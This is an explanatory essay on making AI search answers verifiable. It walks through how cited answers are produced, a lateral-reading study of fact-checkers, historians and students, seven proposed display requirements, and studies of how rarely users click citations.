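# Designing AI answers so that users can verify them the way professional fact-checkers do

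## What there is to verify in an AI answer

An AI answer is text that a chatbot or search engine writes in reply to a question, often with links to web pages. If someone asks whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, is safe, the system might write:

> Aspartame is safe for everyday use. In 2023, experts at the World Health Organization found no evidence that it causes cancer (first link). It is a safe and effective choice for people managing their sugar and calorie intake (second link).

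This answer is invented, but both linked pages exist. The first link leads to IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). IARC is the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, and JECFA is an expert committee on food additives run jointly by the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The second leads to a statement by the Calorie Control Council.

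A reader cannot tell from an AI answer's wording alone whether it is right, so verifying it means using evidence outside the wording to decide whether to believe it. Professional fact-checkers verify an unfamiliar web page by lateral reading, which means leaving the page to learn from other sites about its author, backer and claims. Designers of AI answers can try to give ordinary readers the same ability, or the same benefit for less work, through what they display beside the text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's own count of more than two billion users for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, which people receive without having to seek out a chatbot.

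### How a system produces a cited answer

Google's developer documentation uses a question about who won the 2024 European football championship to show how a model answers with web search. The model first assesses whether a search would improve its answer. If so, it writes one or more queries, runs them, processes the results and writes a reply with links. In the sample reply, the sentence about Spain's 2–1 win over England links to Al Jazeera, and the sentence about Spain's record fourth title links to UEFA, the sport's European governing body. Each link comes with two numbers that mark where the relevant part of the answer begins and ends, so an interface can place the link beside the right sentence. The numbers don't show where the evidence is on the linked page.

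A model can wrongly decide that a question doesn't need a search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, written for developers, the company's model Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when it concerns established facts or the fundamentals of science. A direct answer draws on what the model learned in training, so the reader has no page to open, and the information may be out of date. For example, a model could easily treat the safety of a sweetener used since the 1980s as an established fact and answer without searching, even after an agency has published a new assessment.

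When the model does search, it rarely uses the user's own words. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, for a particular compound and conference. It may also use the person's approximate location and saved memories, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may get a search for vegan ones. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar process called "query fan-out", in which a question about a lawn full of weeds may become several simultaneous searches, including one for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

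This rewriting affects which evidence is found. If a user asks whether aspartame is safe, a search for its approved daily intake and a search for its cancer classification are both reasonable, but they favour different documents. The rewriting can also change the language of the search. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the searches behind ChatGPT's answers and found that it often searched only in English when the question was in Chinese.

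ChatGPT then selects which pages to cite, and it may retrieve dozens but cite only a handful. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent commercial questions to the system through its programming interface and compared the pages it retrieved with the pages it cited. The cited pages all came from the retrieved set, so a study or news report that the search missed could not be cited. When Chen and Koudas shuffled the order of the sources, the model behind ChatGPT was more likely to cite a page if it came first. Jiang and colleagues repeated the same questions and got substantially different sets of pages, so two people who ask about aspartame on the same afternoon may have different evidence to check. Google states that it applies stricter standards to the sources AI Overviews show for questions about health or money, but readers have no direct way to see what those standards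 are.

A model can introduce errors when it writes an answer, even if it has retrieved good pages. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes models dropping a critical qualifier, reversing the direction of a claim, or attaching a claim to a context that changes its meaning. A model can also mix remembered material with what it retrieved, with nothing in the text to distinguish the two. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT recommended brands that none of its cited pages mentioned.

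Last come the links, and systems attach them in different ways. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes three designs:

- ChatGPT's search mode and Perplexity, an AI search engine, insert links while writing. The model may overlook a relevant source as it goes.
- Claude's search mode works from passages selected beforehand. This makes it harder for the model to stray beyond the evidence, but a passage that the selection missed will not get a citation.
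- Other systems write the whole answer first and then look for pages that match it. An invented claim can survive if the matching step wrongly accepts a page as support.

The excerpt shown with a citation may support only part of the sentence it accompanies. In a sample answer in Anthropic's documentation, Claude gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's date of birth and his birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan, and links both to Wikipedia. The link comes with an excerpt of up to 150 characters from the cited page. This one includes the date but ends before mentioning Petoskey. The full article may well settle where Shannon was born, but a reader who saw only the excerpt could confirm only the date.

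### Three questions about one answer

OpenAI warns that citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect". It advises users to open a cited source to check that it supports the answer, to look at its date, and to use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. This advice covers two separate questions, whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the source is reliable. It does not cover whether the answer has left out important evidence.

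A cited page supports a claim if a reader can find the claim on that page. The first link in the aspartame answer fails this test. IARC cited "limited evidence" that aspartame causes cancer in humans and classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", but the answer reported this weak evidence as no evidence. The second link passes because the Calorie Control Council does describe aspartame as a "safe and effective choice".

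Source reliability is whether the person or organisation behind a page should be believed on the matter. IARC and JECFA are public bodies whose job is to assess this kind of evidence, and they are the best authorities on their own conclusions. The Calorie Control Council describes itself, at the foot of its statement, as an association representing the low- and reduced-calorie food and beverage industry. Its name could belong to a public health agency, and a reader who looked only for the supporting sentence would probably miss the description. Other facts about the council are not on its page. For example, the Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative news organisation, reported on the council's efforts to discredit a paper about artificial sweeteners by the researcher Susan Swithers.

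The council's claim may still be true despite its interest in the outcome. In the press release behind the first link, JECFA reaffirmed an acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2.8 grams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. That is a much better reason to think ordinary consumption is safe than the word of a trade association, but the answer attributed its reassurance to the council.

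Suppose the system rewrites the faulty sentence to mention only JECFA's decision on daily intake and keeps the same link. The page supports the new sentence and the source is strong, but the answer still leaves out IARC's classification, which came out on the same day. Reporting the classification alone would also mislead, because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while JECFA assesses how much of it people can safely consume. A reader who opened the link would find the classification in the same sentence of the press release as JECFA's decision. Missing evidence is harder to notice when it is on a page that the answer does not cite, perhaps one that the search never returned. A reader could then open every link and find every claim supported by a reliable source, yet remain unaware of that evidence.

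Seo and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a source supports a claim and whether it is a suitable source. In their scheme, suitability depends on the question, so a personal blog may be good enough for everyday cooking but a poor basis for medical advice. They also ask whether a page's purpose fits the user's need, which catches promotional material cited for a factual answer. But their scheme scores citations one at a time, so it cannot detect evidence that the answer as a whole fails to cite. Detecting such omissions requires someone who already knows the subject or who searches beyond the links.

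Checking source quality separately from whether the sources support the claims also helps identify what to fix. Xu and colleagues point out that if good sources reliably led to well-supported claims, better sourcing would fix both problems. If the two vary independently, a system could cite only public health agencies and still misreport what they say. A claim can also be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. If the football answer had linked Spain's victory to a page about ticket prices, the claim would have been correct but unsupported.

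### The conclusion comes first

A traditional search results page leaves more of this work in view. For the aspartame question, it might list the IARC and JECFA press release, the council's statement and a newspaper report, each with its publisher's name and a line or two of text. The reader would see competing sources before reaching any conclusion. Google chose and ordered the results, as Xu and colleagues note, but users decided what to read and whom to trust. An AI answer gives the conclusion first and the sources afterward as links, and it presents the cancer agency and the trade association in the same tone. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, add that a single assistant may now generate a claim, name the authority behind it and describe the evidence.

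Ranking search results is also a form of selection, and a hurried person can open the top result and stop there. But that person has to pick a source to read anything longer than a snippet, while someone reading an AI answer can finish without picking one. AI Overviews put both formats on the same screen, with the competing sources listed below the AI's conclusion.

Biswas and Lin also distinguish language that suggests evidence from material a reader can inspect. In their example, an assistant writes "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" but does not provide the notice. The aspartame answer would sound just as well sourced if someone deleted both links. A link is an improvement because it lets readers inspect the page, but it does not establish that the page supports the claim.

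### Trust, reliance and verification

The human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty, a definition that *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) uses. Reliance is the act of using what the system produced. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) treats reliance as something an observer can see and measure, which is not true of trust.

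Whether people check an AI answer often doesn't match how much they trust the system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A shopper may doubt the aspartame answer and buy the diet drink anyway. Someone who trusts the chatbot may still check its answer because a relative is ill. *Verification Without Distrust* raises the possibility that people check everyday chatbot answers as a routine, regardless of how much they trust the system. Part of its argument is that earlier research had not directly tested whether trust reduces verification in open-ended conversation. If people do check this way, a design can encourage checking without first making them suspicious.

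Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" is a borderline case of verification. Biswas and Lin count such a message as checking, but they observe that it can send the user back to the system that made the claim. It becomes verification only if the reply leads the user to evidence from outside that system.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described the same two failures in people's use of automation in general, calling them misuse and disuse. Someone who believes, after reading the aspartame answer, that experts found no evidence of a cancer risk has overrelied on it. Someone who dismisses an accurate sentence about the daily intake limit because a machine wrote it has underrelied. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance, though researchers have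 studied it less.

Both terms describe outcomes, which may not show what the user did. A user who accepts a correct answer without looking at any sources has made neither error, even though they verified nothing. Another may try to check an answer by opening the council's page, find the claim there, and accept the answer even though it is misleading. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* objects to measures based only on outcomes because they cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

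Anyone testing a design also has to measure both errors together: accepting wrong answers (overreliance) and rejecting correct ones. If an experiment showed participants only wrong answers, a warning so alarming that people rejected every answer would look like a complete success because it would eliminate overreliance.

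## How fact-checkers, historians and students judged the same websites

In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Stanford education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew gave the same web pages to 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates, and recorded what each person did and said. They described lateral reading after watching the fact-checkers work.

The researchers expected all three groups to do well. Historians learn to ask who wrote a document and under what circumstances. Fact-checkers vet online information for a living. The first-year students attended a university that rejected 95% of applicants, and each spent at least four hours a day online. Wineburg called the group "the opposite of a random sample" in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility of information online*. The study can therefore show whether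 intelligence and scholarly training are enough to judge a website well, but not how well an average person would do.

Each participant sat at a laptop for about 45 minutes and worked through six tasks on the live web, thinking aloud. They could follow links, open new tabs and search for anything, and the researchers reminded them before each task to do what they would normally do. The tasks had limits of five or ten minutes because people rarely spend long on a web page. Wineburg and McGrew cite Microsoft researchers who found that visits to 80% of about 206,000 pages lasted no more than 70 seconds.

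The working paper covers three of the six tasks. For each one, Wineburg and McGrew wrote a rubric for scoring the quality of a participant's conclusion. To test the scoring, McGrew and an assistant who had not helped write the rubrics scored about a quarter of the data, and they agreed 92% of the time.

### Two organisations of paediatricians

In the first task, participants had up to five minutes for each of two web pages about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has perhaps 200 to 500 members. The College's article advised schools not to build anti-bullying programmes around any particular group of students, which sounds even-handed to a reader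 who doesn't know the College's position on homosexuality.

Participants earned two points for a specific and correct description of an organisation, one for a vague description, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as treating the two organisations as equally trustworthy. The fact-checkers averaged 2.0 on both sites. The historians averaged 0.7 on the College's site and 1.2 on the Academy's, while the students averaged 0.16 and 0.4. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians would not say which was more reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

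The participant called Checker C in the paper spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing the organisation's name into Google. He opened its Wikipedia entry and learned that the College was a socially conservative group, founded in protest at the Academy's support for adoption by gay couples. The entry linked to a *Boston Globe* story and to reports from two civil rights organisations. After a minute and 20 seconds he went back to the article and stopped at the phrase "no group should be singled out". He explained that this was often code for students who are more likely to be bullied, such as gay students or students of colour, and said he would never have known this from the article alone.

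Wineburg and McGrew borrow a term from navigation and call this taking bearings, which means finding out what a source is before reading it closely. Checker C needed the background first because it changed what the sentence meant. The fact-checkers left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for the eight historians who left it and 100 seconds for the 16 students who did.

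Taking bearings can begin on the site itself. Two fact-checkers said they first opened the College's "About" page. Historian H opened its list of resources, followed a link to the evangelical organisation Focus on the Family, and guessed correctly that the College had an agenda concerning homosexuality. The College's mission statement openly called a married mother and father the best setting for a child's development, so readers who looked could have learned a good deal without leaving the site. Seven of the ten historians never took bearings, and another did so only after analysing the article for four minutes.

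Seven of the ten historians treated the reference list at the bottom of the College's article as a reason to trust the page. "They're citing real journals so I trust them a little bit more," said Historian K. Historian I looked over the footnotes and concluded, "I can trust this site." Six of the ten references led to peer-reviewed journal articles, and the other four led to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group.

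The historians commented on the names of the journals the College cited, but a respectable journal's name does not show that the College reported the journal's findings accurately. Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health, once complained that the College had taken language from his book out of context and presented misleading information. Readers of an AI answer can likewise mistake a link to a respectable source for evidence that the answer reports that source accurately.

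The students relied even more on appearances. Nine of the 25 never left the College's article. Student 19 liked its bullet points, section headings and lack of banner advertisements. Student 18 noticed the ".org" address and thought a government agency might have subsidised the site, although almost anyone can register one. Only three students worked out how the two organisations' views differed.

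Vertical reading means judging a page by its own contents and appearance, as the reader's eyes move up and down that one page. Wineburg and McGrew explain its failures with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's representativeness heuristic, in which people judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. The College's article looked like medical research because it had an abstract, a medical doctor's name and a list of references, all of which anyone trying to mislead readers can supply.

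### The hidden backer of minimumwage.com

The second task used an article on minimumwage.com arguing that if the United States followed Denmark in raising wages, food would cost more and jobs would be harder to find. The article linked to *The New York Times* and the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The site's "About" page named the Employment Policies Institute as its parent and described the institute as a non-profit research organisation that sponsors nonpartisan work. But Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created both the site and the institute.

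A careful reader could have learned the College's views from its own site, but neither website disclosed Berman and Company's role, so vertical reading would not have revealed it.

Participants had five minutes to evaluate minimumwage.com. Those who had not reached the institute's website by then were given a hint that another person or organisation paid for the site, and up to three more minutes to find out who. Participants scored zero if they judged the site only by surface features, two points if they named the institute but accepted it as a nonpartisan research body, three if they recognised it as an advocacy group, and four if they traced it to Berman and Company.

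| Group | Average score out of 4, before any hint | Average time to reach the institute | Number who found Berman | Average time among those who found Berman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 3.3 | 51 seconds | 10 of 10 | 3 min 25 s |
| Historians | 1.3 | 3 min 40 s | 6 of 10 | 6 min |
| Students | 0.52 | 5 min 18 s | 10 of 25 | 6 min 59 s |

The last column understates the fact-checkers' advantage because it leaves out the four historians and 15 students who never found the firm.

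Checker A looked at the article for six seconds and clicked on "About", where she found the institute's name. She opened the institute's website in a new tab, spent three seconds on its home page, then went to its description of itself as a non-profit that studies public policy. "This is profoundly not helpful," she said. She knew that she could learn little from an organisation's non-profit status about whose interests it serves.

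After just over half a minute, she opened another tab and searched Google for the institute's name. She skipped the first four results and chose SourceWatch, a reference site about lobbying and public relations. There she read that the institute was one of several front groups created by a PR firm. Further down the page, she found a quotation from a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office there.

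At one minute and 27 seconds, she clicked on SourceWatch's citation for the quotation. It led to a National Public Radio story, and she used the browser's find command to jump to the part about the institute. A little over two minutes into the task, she concluded that the institute was not a legitimate organisation and that its staff worked for the PR firm. She returned to minimumwage.com only after reaching this conclusion.

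This is lateral reading, named for the row of tabs that opens across the top of the browser. The fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before they reached their conclusions. Checker A didn't accept SourceWatch's account until she had traced it to a reporter who had been to the building.

Historian K also had the right idea. About a minute into the task, she opened a new tab to look up minimumwage.com, but she typed "minimum wage.com", with a space after "minimum" and without quotation marks or an extra word such as "funding". Every result came from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?" to the search and got another page of useless results. She gave up searching, went back to the article and opened the site's "Research" tab to see whether she could judge the quality of its studies herself.

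Historian K had already left the page, so she needed a better search rather than advice to leave. An AI system that rewrites a question into several queries could include one about who funds a site, even if the user hadn't thought to ask. Her results page also shows how one organisation can fill a list of links that seems to come from several sources.

After five minutes, 80% of the students had not looked into who was behind the site. One, a prospective chemical engineer, spent two minutes playing with an interactive map of minimum wages and unemployment by state, longer than he had spent on the article.

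### Who paid for the Vergara lawsuit

The third task began with a question instead of a website. Participants had to find out who had paid for *Vergara v. California*, a case in which nine public school students sued the state over laws that protected teachers' jobs. They read a short news report on paper, learned that the case had cost more than a million dollars, and then had five minutes to search online. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded the organisation Students Matter.

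The rubric gave no points to participants who never identified Welch. Those who found the name on one questionable site earned one point, and those who confirmed it only on other questionable sites earned two. Finding it in a source with well-established credentials, such as the *Los Angeles Times*, earned three, and also confirming it elsewhere earned four. The fact-checkers averaged 3.6, the historians 2.4 and the students 2.3. In the pairwise comparisons Wineburg and McGrew report, only the difference between fact-checkers and students was statistically significant.

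This time the fact-checkers were the slowest, taking an average of 2 minutes 8 seconds to find Welch's name, compared with 2 minutes 1 second for the historians and 1 minute 42 seconds for the students. Times varied so much within each group that these small differences may be due to chance. The fact-checkers spent more of their time choosing sources and confirming the answer.

In only 34 seconds, Student 17 searched for the name of the case, glanced at the Students Matter website, and found Welch's name on vergaratrial.com. He accepted the name without mentioning that the California Federation of Teachers, a union, had created the site.

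Checker D ran the same search but quickly added "court records" to it. She then read the results page for nearly 20 seconds before clicking anything. She skipped the first three results, which all came from Students Matter, as well as the union's site and an organisation she didn't recognise. She used keyboard shortcuts to open Wikipedia and three news articles in background tabs without looking away from the list. In the Wikipedia entry, she jumped to the section on the litigants and found Welch's name 50 seconds into the task. She then searched the *Washington Post* article for "Welch" and confirmed his role.

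Click restraint is the habit of scanning a whole list of search results before opening any. The list shows web addresses, publishers' names and a few words from each page, which a practised reader can use to rule out weak sources without opening them. Fact-checkers "don't confuse reliability with page rank", Wineburg told the US journalism institute Poynter (2017).

Student 17 was right about Welch, but his evidence was weaker than Checker D's. If the partisan site had been wrong, nothing he did could have exposed the error.

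Historian N never found Welch. He went to Wikipedia first, used it to find a link to the original court filing, and spent nearly three minutes reading the filing, which didn't mention Welch. He then searched again and reached the Students Matter website, where he recognised the lead lawyer's name. When time ran out, he could say only that the students' legal team had "deep legal pockets". A legal filing need not identify who is paying the lawyers, although looking for primary sources is good practice for someone writing a history of the case.

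### How far the results reach

Two of the groups had only ten people each, so one or two individuals can shift an average considerably. Two of the historians, H and S, worked much like the fact-checkers. They left minimumwage.com's article after an average of 26 seconds, while the other eight took more than two minutes. A researcher also watched the participants and warned them when a minute remained, and the participants had not chosen the sites they judged. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge these limitations and add that other experts, such as librarians or experienced Wikipedia editors, might have been worth studying.

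The choice of sites matters most for anyone who designs AI answers. Journalists, Wikipedia editors or campaigners had already investigated the College and the Employment Policies Institute, so a good search for either name turned up something useful. A search for a new blog or a small company may return only its own pages. The study doesn't show how well lateral reading works for sites like these.

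The first two tasks also rewarded participants for finding out who was behind a site, which was the first thing fact-checkers asked. Participants did not have to determine whether the College's advice about bullying would work or whether higher wages raise food prices. An article that serves the restaurant industry may be right about prices, just as the Calorie Control Council may be right about aspartame. Lateral reading gives readers good grounds for deciding how much to trust a source, but it may not show whether the source's claim is true.

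*Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (McGrew and Wineburg, 2019), the journal version of the study, concludes that fact-checkers reached better-founded judgements "in a fraction of the time". That describes the first two tasks well, but not the Vergara search. Historians' training may help more on a different kind of problem. In *Internet or Archive?*, McGrew asked the same three kinds of participant to research a contentious historical claim online, and found efficient ways of reaching reliable information among both fact-checkers and historians.

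### What fact-checkers want AI tools to show

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of those that answered its questions about AI, 77.4% used it for research or gathering information. Looking three years ahead, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role in their work, while 5.8% expected it to take the lead.

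For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in mid-2024, for about an hour each. They asked how the interviewees reach their verdicts and what an automated tool would have to explain. The interviewees' reservations are informative because checking sources is their job.

The most prominent theme was that other people should be able to repeat a fact-check. A Polish fact-checker described telling readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to look at. The network's code of principles similarly requires members to document their work well enough for others to replicate it. The interviewees wanted the same kind of information from an AI tool, including what it had searched for, which sources it had checked and why it had selected some of them as evidence.

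They wanted tools explained in terms that a journalist would use. One US journalist recalled a tool whose only explanation was a link to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she couldn't follow. She would have understood if she had been told that the tool searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords.

The interviewees also wanted to know exactly where to look. If a tool judged a video manipulated, a Polish fact-checker wanted the timestamps of the suspicious moments so that she could examine them and show them to her readers. For a written source, the equivalent is the passage that led to the conclusion.

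Several fact-checkers found confidence percentages unhelpful. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked one. Another said a 70% score with no explanation would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as a key report coming from a scientist with several retracted papers. Fact-checkers often contact officials or academics when the evidence they need isn't public. Warren and colleagues infer that a tool should identify such gaps and explain what is missing, so that a person can find it.

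The interviewees strongly preferred primary sources, such as court documents, official statements and raw data. One avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". This preference is consistent with Checkers C and D turning to Wikipedia, because they used it for a different purpose. Although an organisation's own documents are the best evidence of what it said, they are a poor guide to whether to believe it, so Checker C needed an outsider's account.

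These professionals would keep checking even if they were given better explanations. The US journalist said she would still open every source to make sure it matched what the AI had written. She also worried that a tool might hallucinate its account of how it had worked. In *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations, who reported continuing trouble with tracing sources and with hallucinations.

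What helps a professional may not help other readers, who have less practice and less reason to be suspicious. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explaining an automated fact-checker's verdicts did not change how true laypeople thought a news story was, but did make them more likely to rely on the system when it was wrong.

### Seven requirements for an AI answer

The fact-checkers' moves and requests can be restated as requirements for what an AI answer displays. A professional could start a check from that display. Readers who open no links will benefit only from what the answer itself shows, so it has to include the most important information.

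1. **Identify who is behind each cited page.** Fact-checkers took bearings before they read closely, so a source note should appear beside the link. For the second link in the aspartame answer, it could read "trade association for the low- and reduced-calorie food and drink industry".

2. **Base the source note on what others have published, and link to it.** Checker A learned almost nothing from the Employment Policies Institute's description of itself. A note on the Calorie Control Council could mention its efforts to discredit a researcher's paper and link to the Center for Public Integrity's report. If one organisation is a front for another, the note should name the one in control.

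3. **Show the available sources together.** Click restraint depends on having a list to scan. The answer could display the publisher, date and title of each page the system considered, including those it didn't cite, so that a reader can see whether it passed over something better.

4. **Quote the passage that supports each claim, from the original document if possible.** Checker A used the find command to get to the relevant lines of a long story, and an excerpt would save the reader that step. Beside the claim that experts found "no evidence" of cancer, an excerpt with the words "possibly carcinogenic to humans" would expose the error.

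5. **Confirm important claims with an independent source.** Checker D looked for Welch's name in a second place after she had found it. The second source must not simply repeat the first or share its owner. Minimumwage.com and the Employment Policies Institute would therefore count as one source, however many of their pages appeared in the answer.

6. **Show the searches and say what they failed to find.** This would let a reader repeat the work or notice a poor query like Historian K's. The list should come from the system's log of the searches it actually ran, because a model asked to describe its own research afterwards may invent some of it.

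7. **Give a reason for any doubt.** A percentage doesn't tell readers what to check. "The cancer agency found only limited evidence in humans" tells them where the uncertainty lies, and they can look for that statement in the agency's press release.

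## How often people check AI answers, and why they skip it

Readers of Google's AI Overviews rarely open the pages that the summaries cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults who had let the Pew Research Center record the addresses of the pages they visited. They clicked a link inside an AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to search pages that had one.

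### Clicks on cited pages

The panel in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* visited Google search pages 91,121 times in March 2025, and 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% for pages without a summary, and they ended their browsing session more often (26% against 16%). They had links to choose from, because 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

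Chapekis and colleagues had to infer clicks from the address each person visited next. In April they ran every search again and looked for that address among the links, counting a click on a citation if it matched one of the first three links in the AI Overview. This method misses people who pressed "Show all" and opened the fourth source, or who opened a citation only after looking at something else. It can also overcount when the same link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, because the researchers credited that click to the summary. Google may also have changed some summaries between March and April.

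A bigger difficulty is that people may click a cited link for reasons other than checking the answer. Someone might open the Calorie Control Council's page to look for recipes, for example. People may also check an answer without clicking a cited link. In about two-thirds of all searches, the person's next step was another Google search or a site that was not among the results, and some of those steps may have been attempts to confirm an answer. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, give people little reason to check anything. The 1% figure is good evidence of how rarely people inspect cited pages, but it doesn't measure how often they verify answers.

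In a more recent experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US desktop users in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension silently removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up the page. Searches that triggered an AI Overview led to an average of 0.38 clicks on outside websites when people could see it, and 0.61 when the extension hid it. Users were assigned to groups at random, so the summaries must have caused the drop. Chapekis and colleagues could show only a correlation between summaries and fewer clicks.

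Agarwal and Sen later reported that links inside the summaries drew only about 8% of all clicks. Similarly, people in the Pew panel who saw a summary clicked one of its links about once for every eight clicks on ordinary results. A third group in the experiment, who got Google's conversational AI Mode whenever they searched, averaged 0.36 outside clicks per search, against 0.52 for people who used Google as usual. Many in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so this result is only suggestive.

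The two studies differ more on how often people click anything. In the experiment, people opened at least one outside page in 28% of searches with a visible AI Overview, roughly three times the Pew rate. Agarwal and Sen chose active desktop users and recorded every click directly, which probably explains much of the gap. The research firm SparkToro found that as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

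Evidence on chatbots is thinner. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems, study the answers and evaluate their accuracy. The researchers didn't mention references. The students hovered over and clicked on references at rates below 25% in every system. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering, which often brings up a preview, and 12% for clicking. The students' satisfaction still mostly averaged above 4 out of 5.

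People who use a chatbot without being asked to judge its accuracy may well check less than these students did. But mouse movements don't show whether a student read a source's title on the screen or already knew the answer, and 12 students are too few to rank the systems. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) tested several ways of displaying citations, and participants opened fewer than one full source per round in every design.

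### Questions and objections in chat logs

Users can also question a doubtful answer in their next message. Biswas and Lin found that 28.7% of 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers either asked for support ("What is your source?") or objected to the answer. The replies came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their conversations collected. A language model classified the replies, starting with 489,283 and excluding about a quarter, for example because the chatbot's answer contained no claim to check.

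This rate can't be compared directly with the 1% for clicks. It excludes users who typed nothing after reading an answer, whether they were satisfied or left to look it up. The logs don't record clicks or outside browsing, so an objection may be based on a document the user has just read or on a hunch. A user who checked an answer elsewhere, found it correct and carried on would count as having accepted it.

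The model's sorting was also imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with the model on 89% of a sample of replies it had labelled as requests for support and 92% of a sample it had labelled as objections, but Biswas and Lin did not measure how many such replies it missed.

Some people check much more than others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, about 71% or more of those replies contained questions or objections. Conversations this sceptical made up 14% of those about technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. The Pew data vary as widely from person to person. In Chapekis and colleagues' statistical model, someone one standard deviation more inclined to click than average had about five times the average person's odds of opening a search result. An AI Overview roughly halved those odds, so a person's own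 habits made the larger difference.

*The Decision to Verify* found the same division under controlled conditions. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some participants checked the answers regardless of the question, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Their choice depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and much less on the specific answer.

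### Wikipedia before chatbots

People rarely checked citations even before they used chatbots. For *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged how readers of English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in March and April 2019, excluding anyone who had edited an article. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile). In 1.4% of page views, they held the cursor over a footnote for more than a second, which displays the reference. Nobody clicked on 93% of the linked sources during that period.

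By that standard, a 1% click rate for AI Overviews is not low. The comparison is rough, since a Wikipedia article can run to thousands of words with its sources at the bottom, while the typical AI Overview in Pew's data was 67 words long and could show three sources beside the text. Wikipedia readers can also rely on other people's checking, because an editor who finds that a reference doesn't support the article can correct it for every later reader. A chatbot may write an answer for only one person, and probably nobody else will check it.

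Piccardi and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia readers turn to references mainly when the article doesn't contain what they want, so many of the clicks probably had little to do with doubt. Readers clicked references on short articles more than twice as often as on long ones (0.68% against 0.27%), even when the comparison was between articles of similar topic and popularity. They also clicked more on lower-quality articles, and on references about births, deaths and marriages.

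Readers may also have trusted the weaker articles less, in which case some of those clicks were checks. Agarwal and Sen's experiment favours the first explanation. People who no longer saw an AI Overview opened more pages, and the simplest reason is that they still needed an answer. If people click mostly to find information, a system that supplies it removes their main reason to open a source, and they also skip any checking they would have done along the way.

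### What people say they do

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). 947 people said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

These answers are compatible with the click data, because the survey shows that almost everyone has checked a chatbot at some point but gives little information about how often. Someone who checks one answer in fifty is counted in the 94.7%. The three most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and finding out what other people had said about the topic online. The first and third don't involve clicking on citations, so the click data must miss some real checking.

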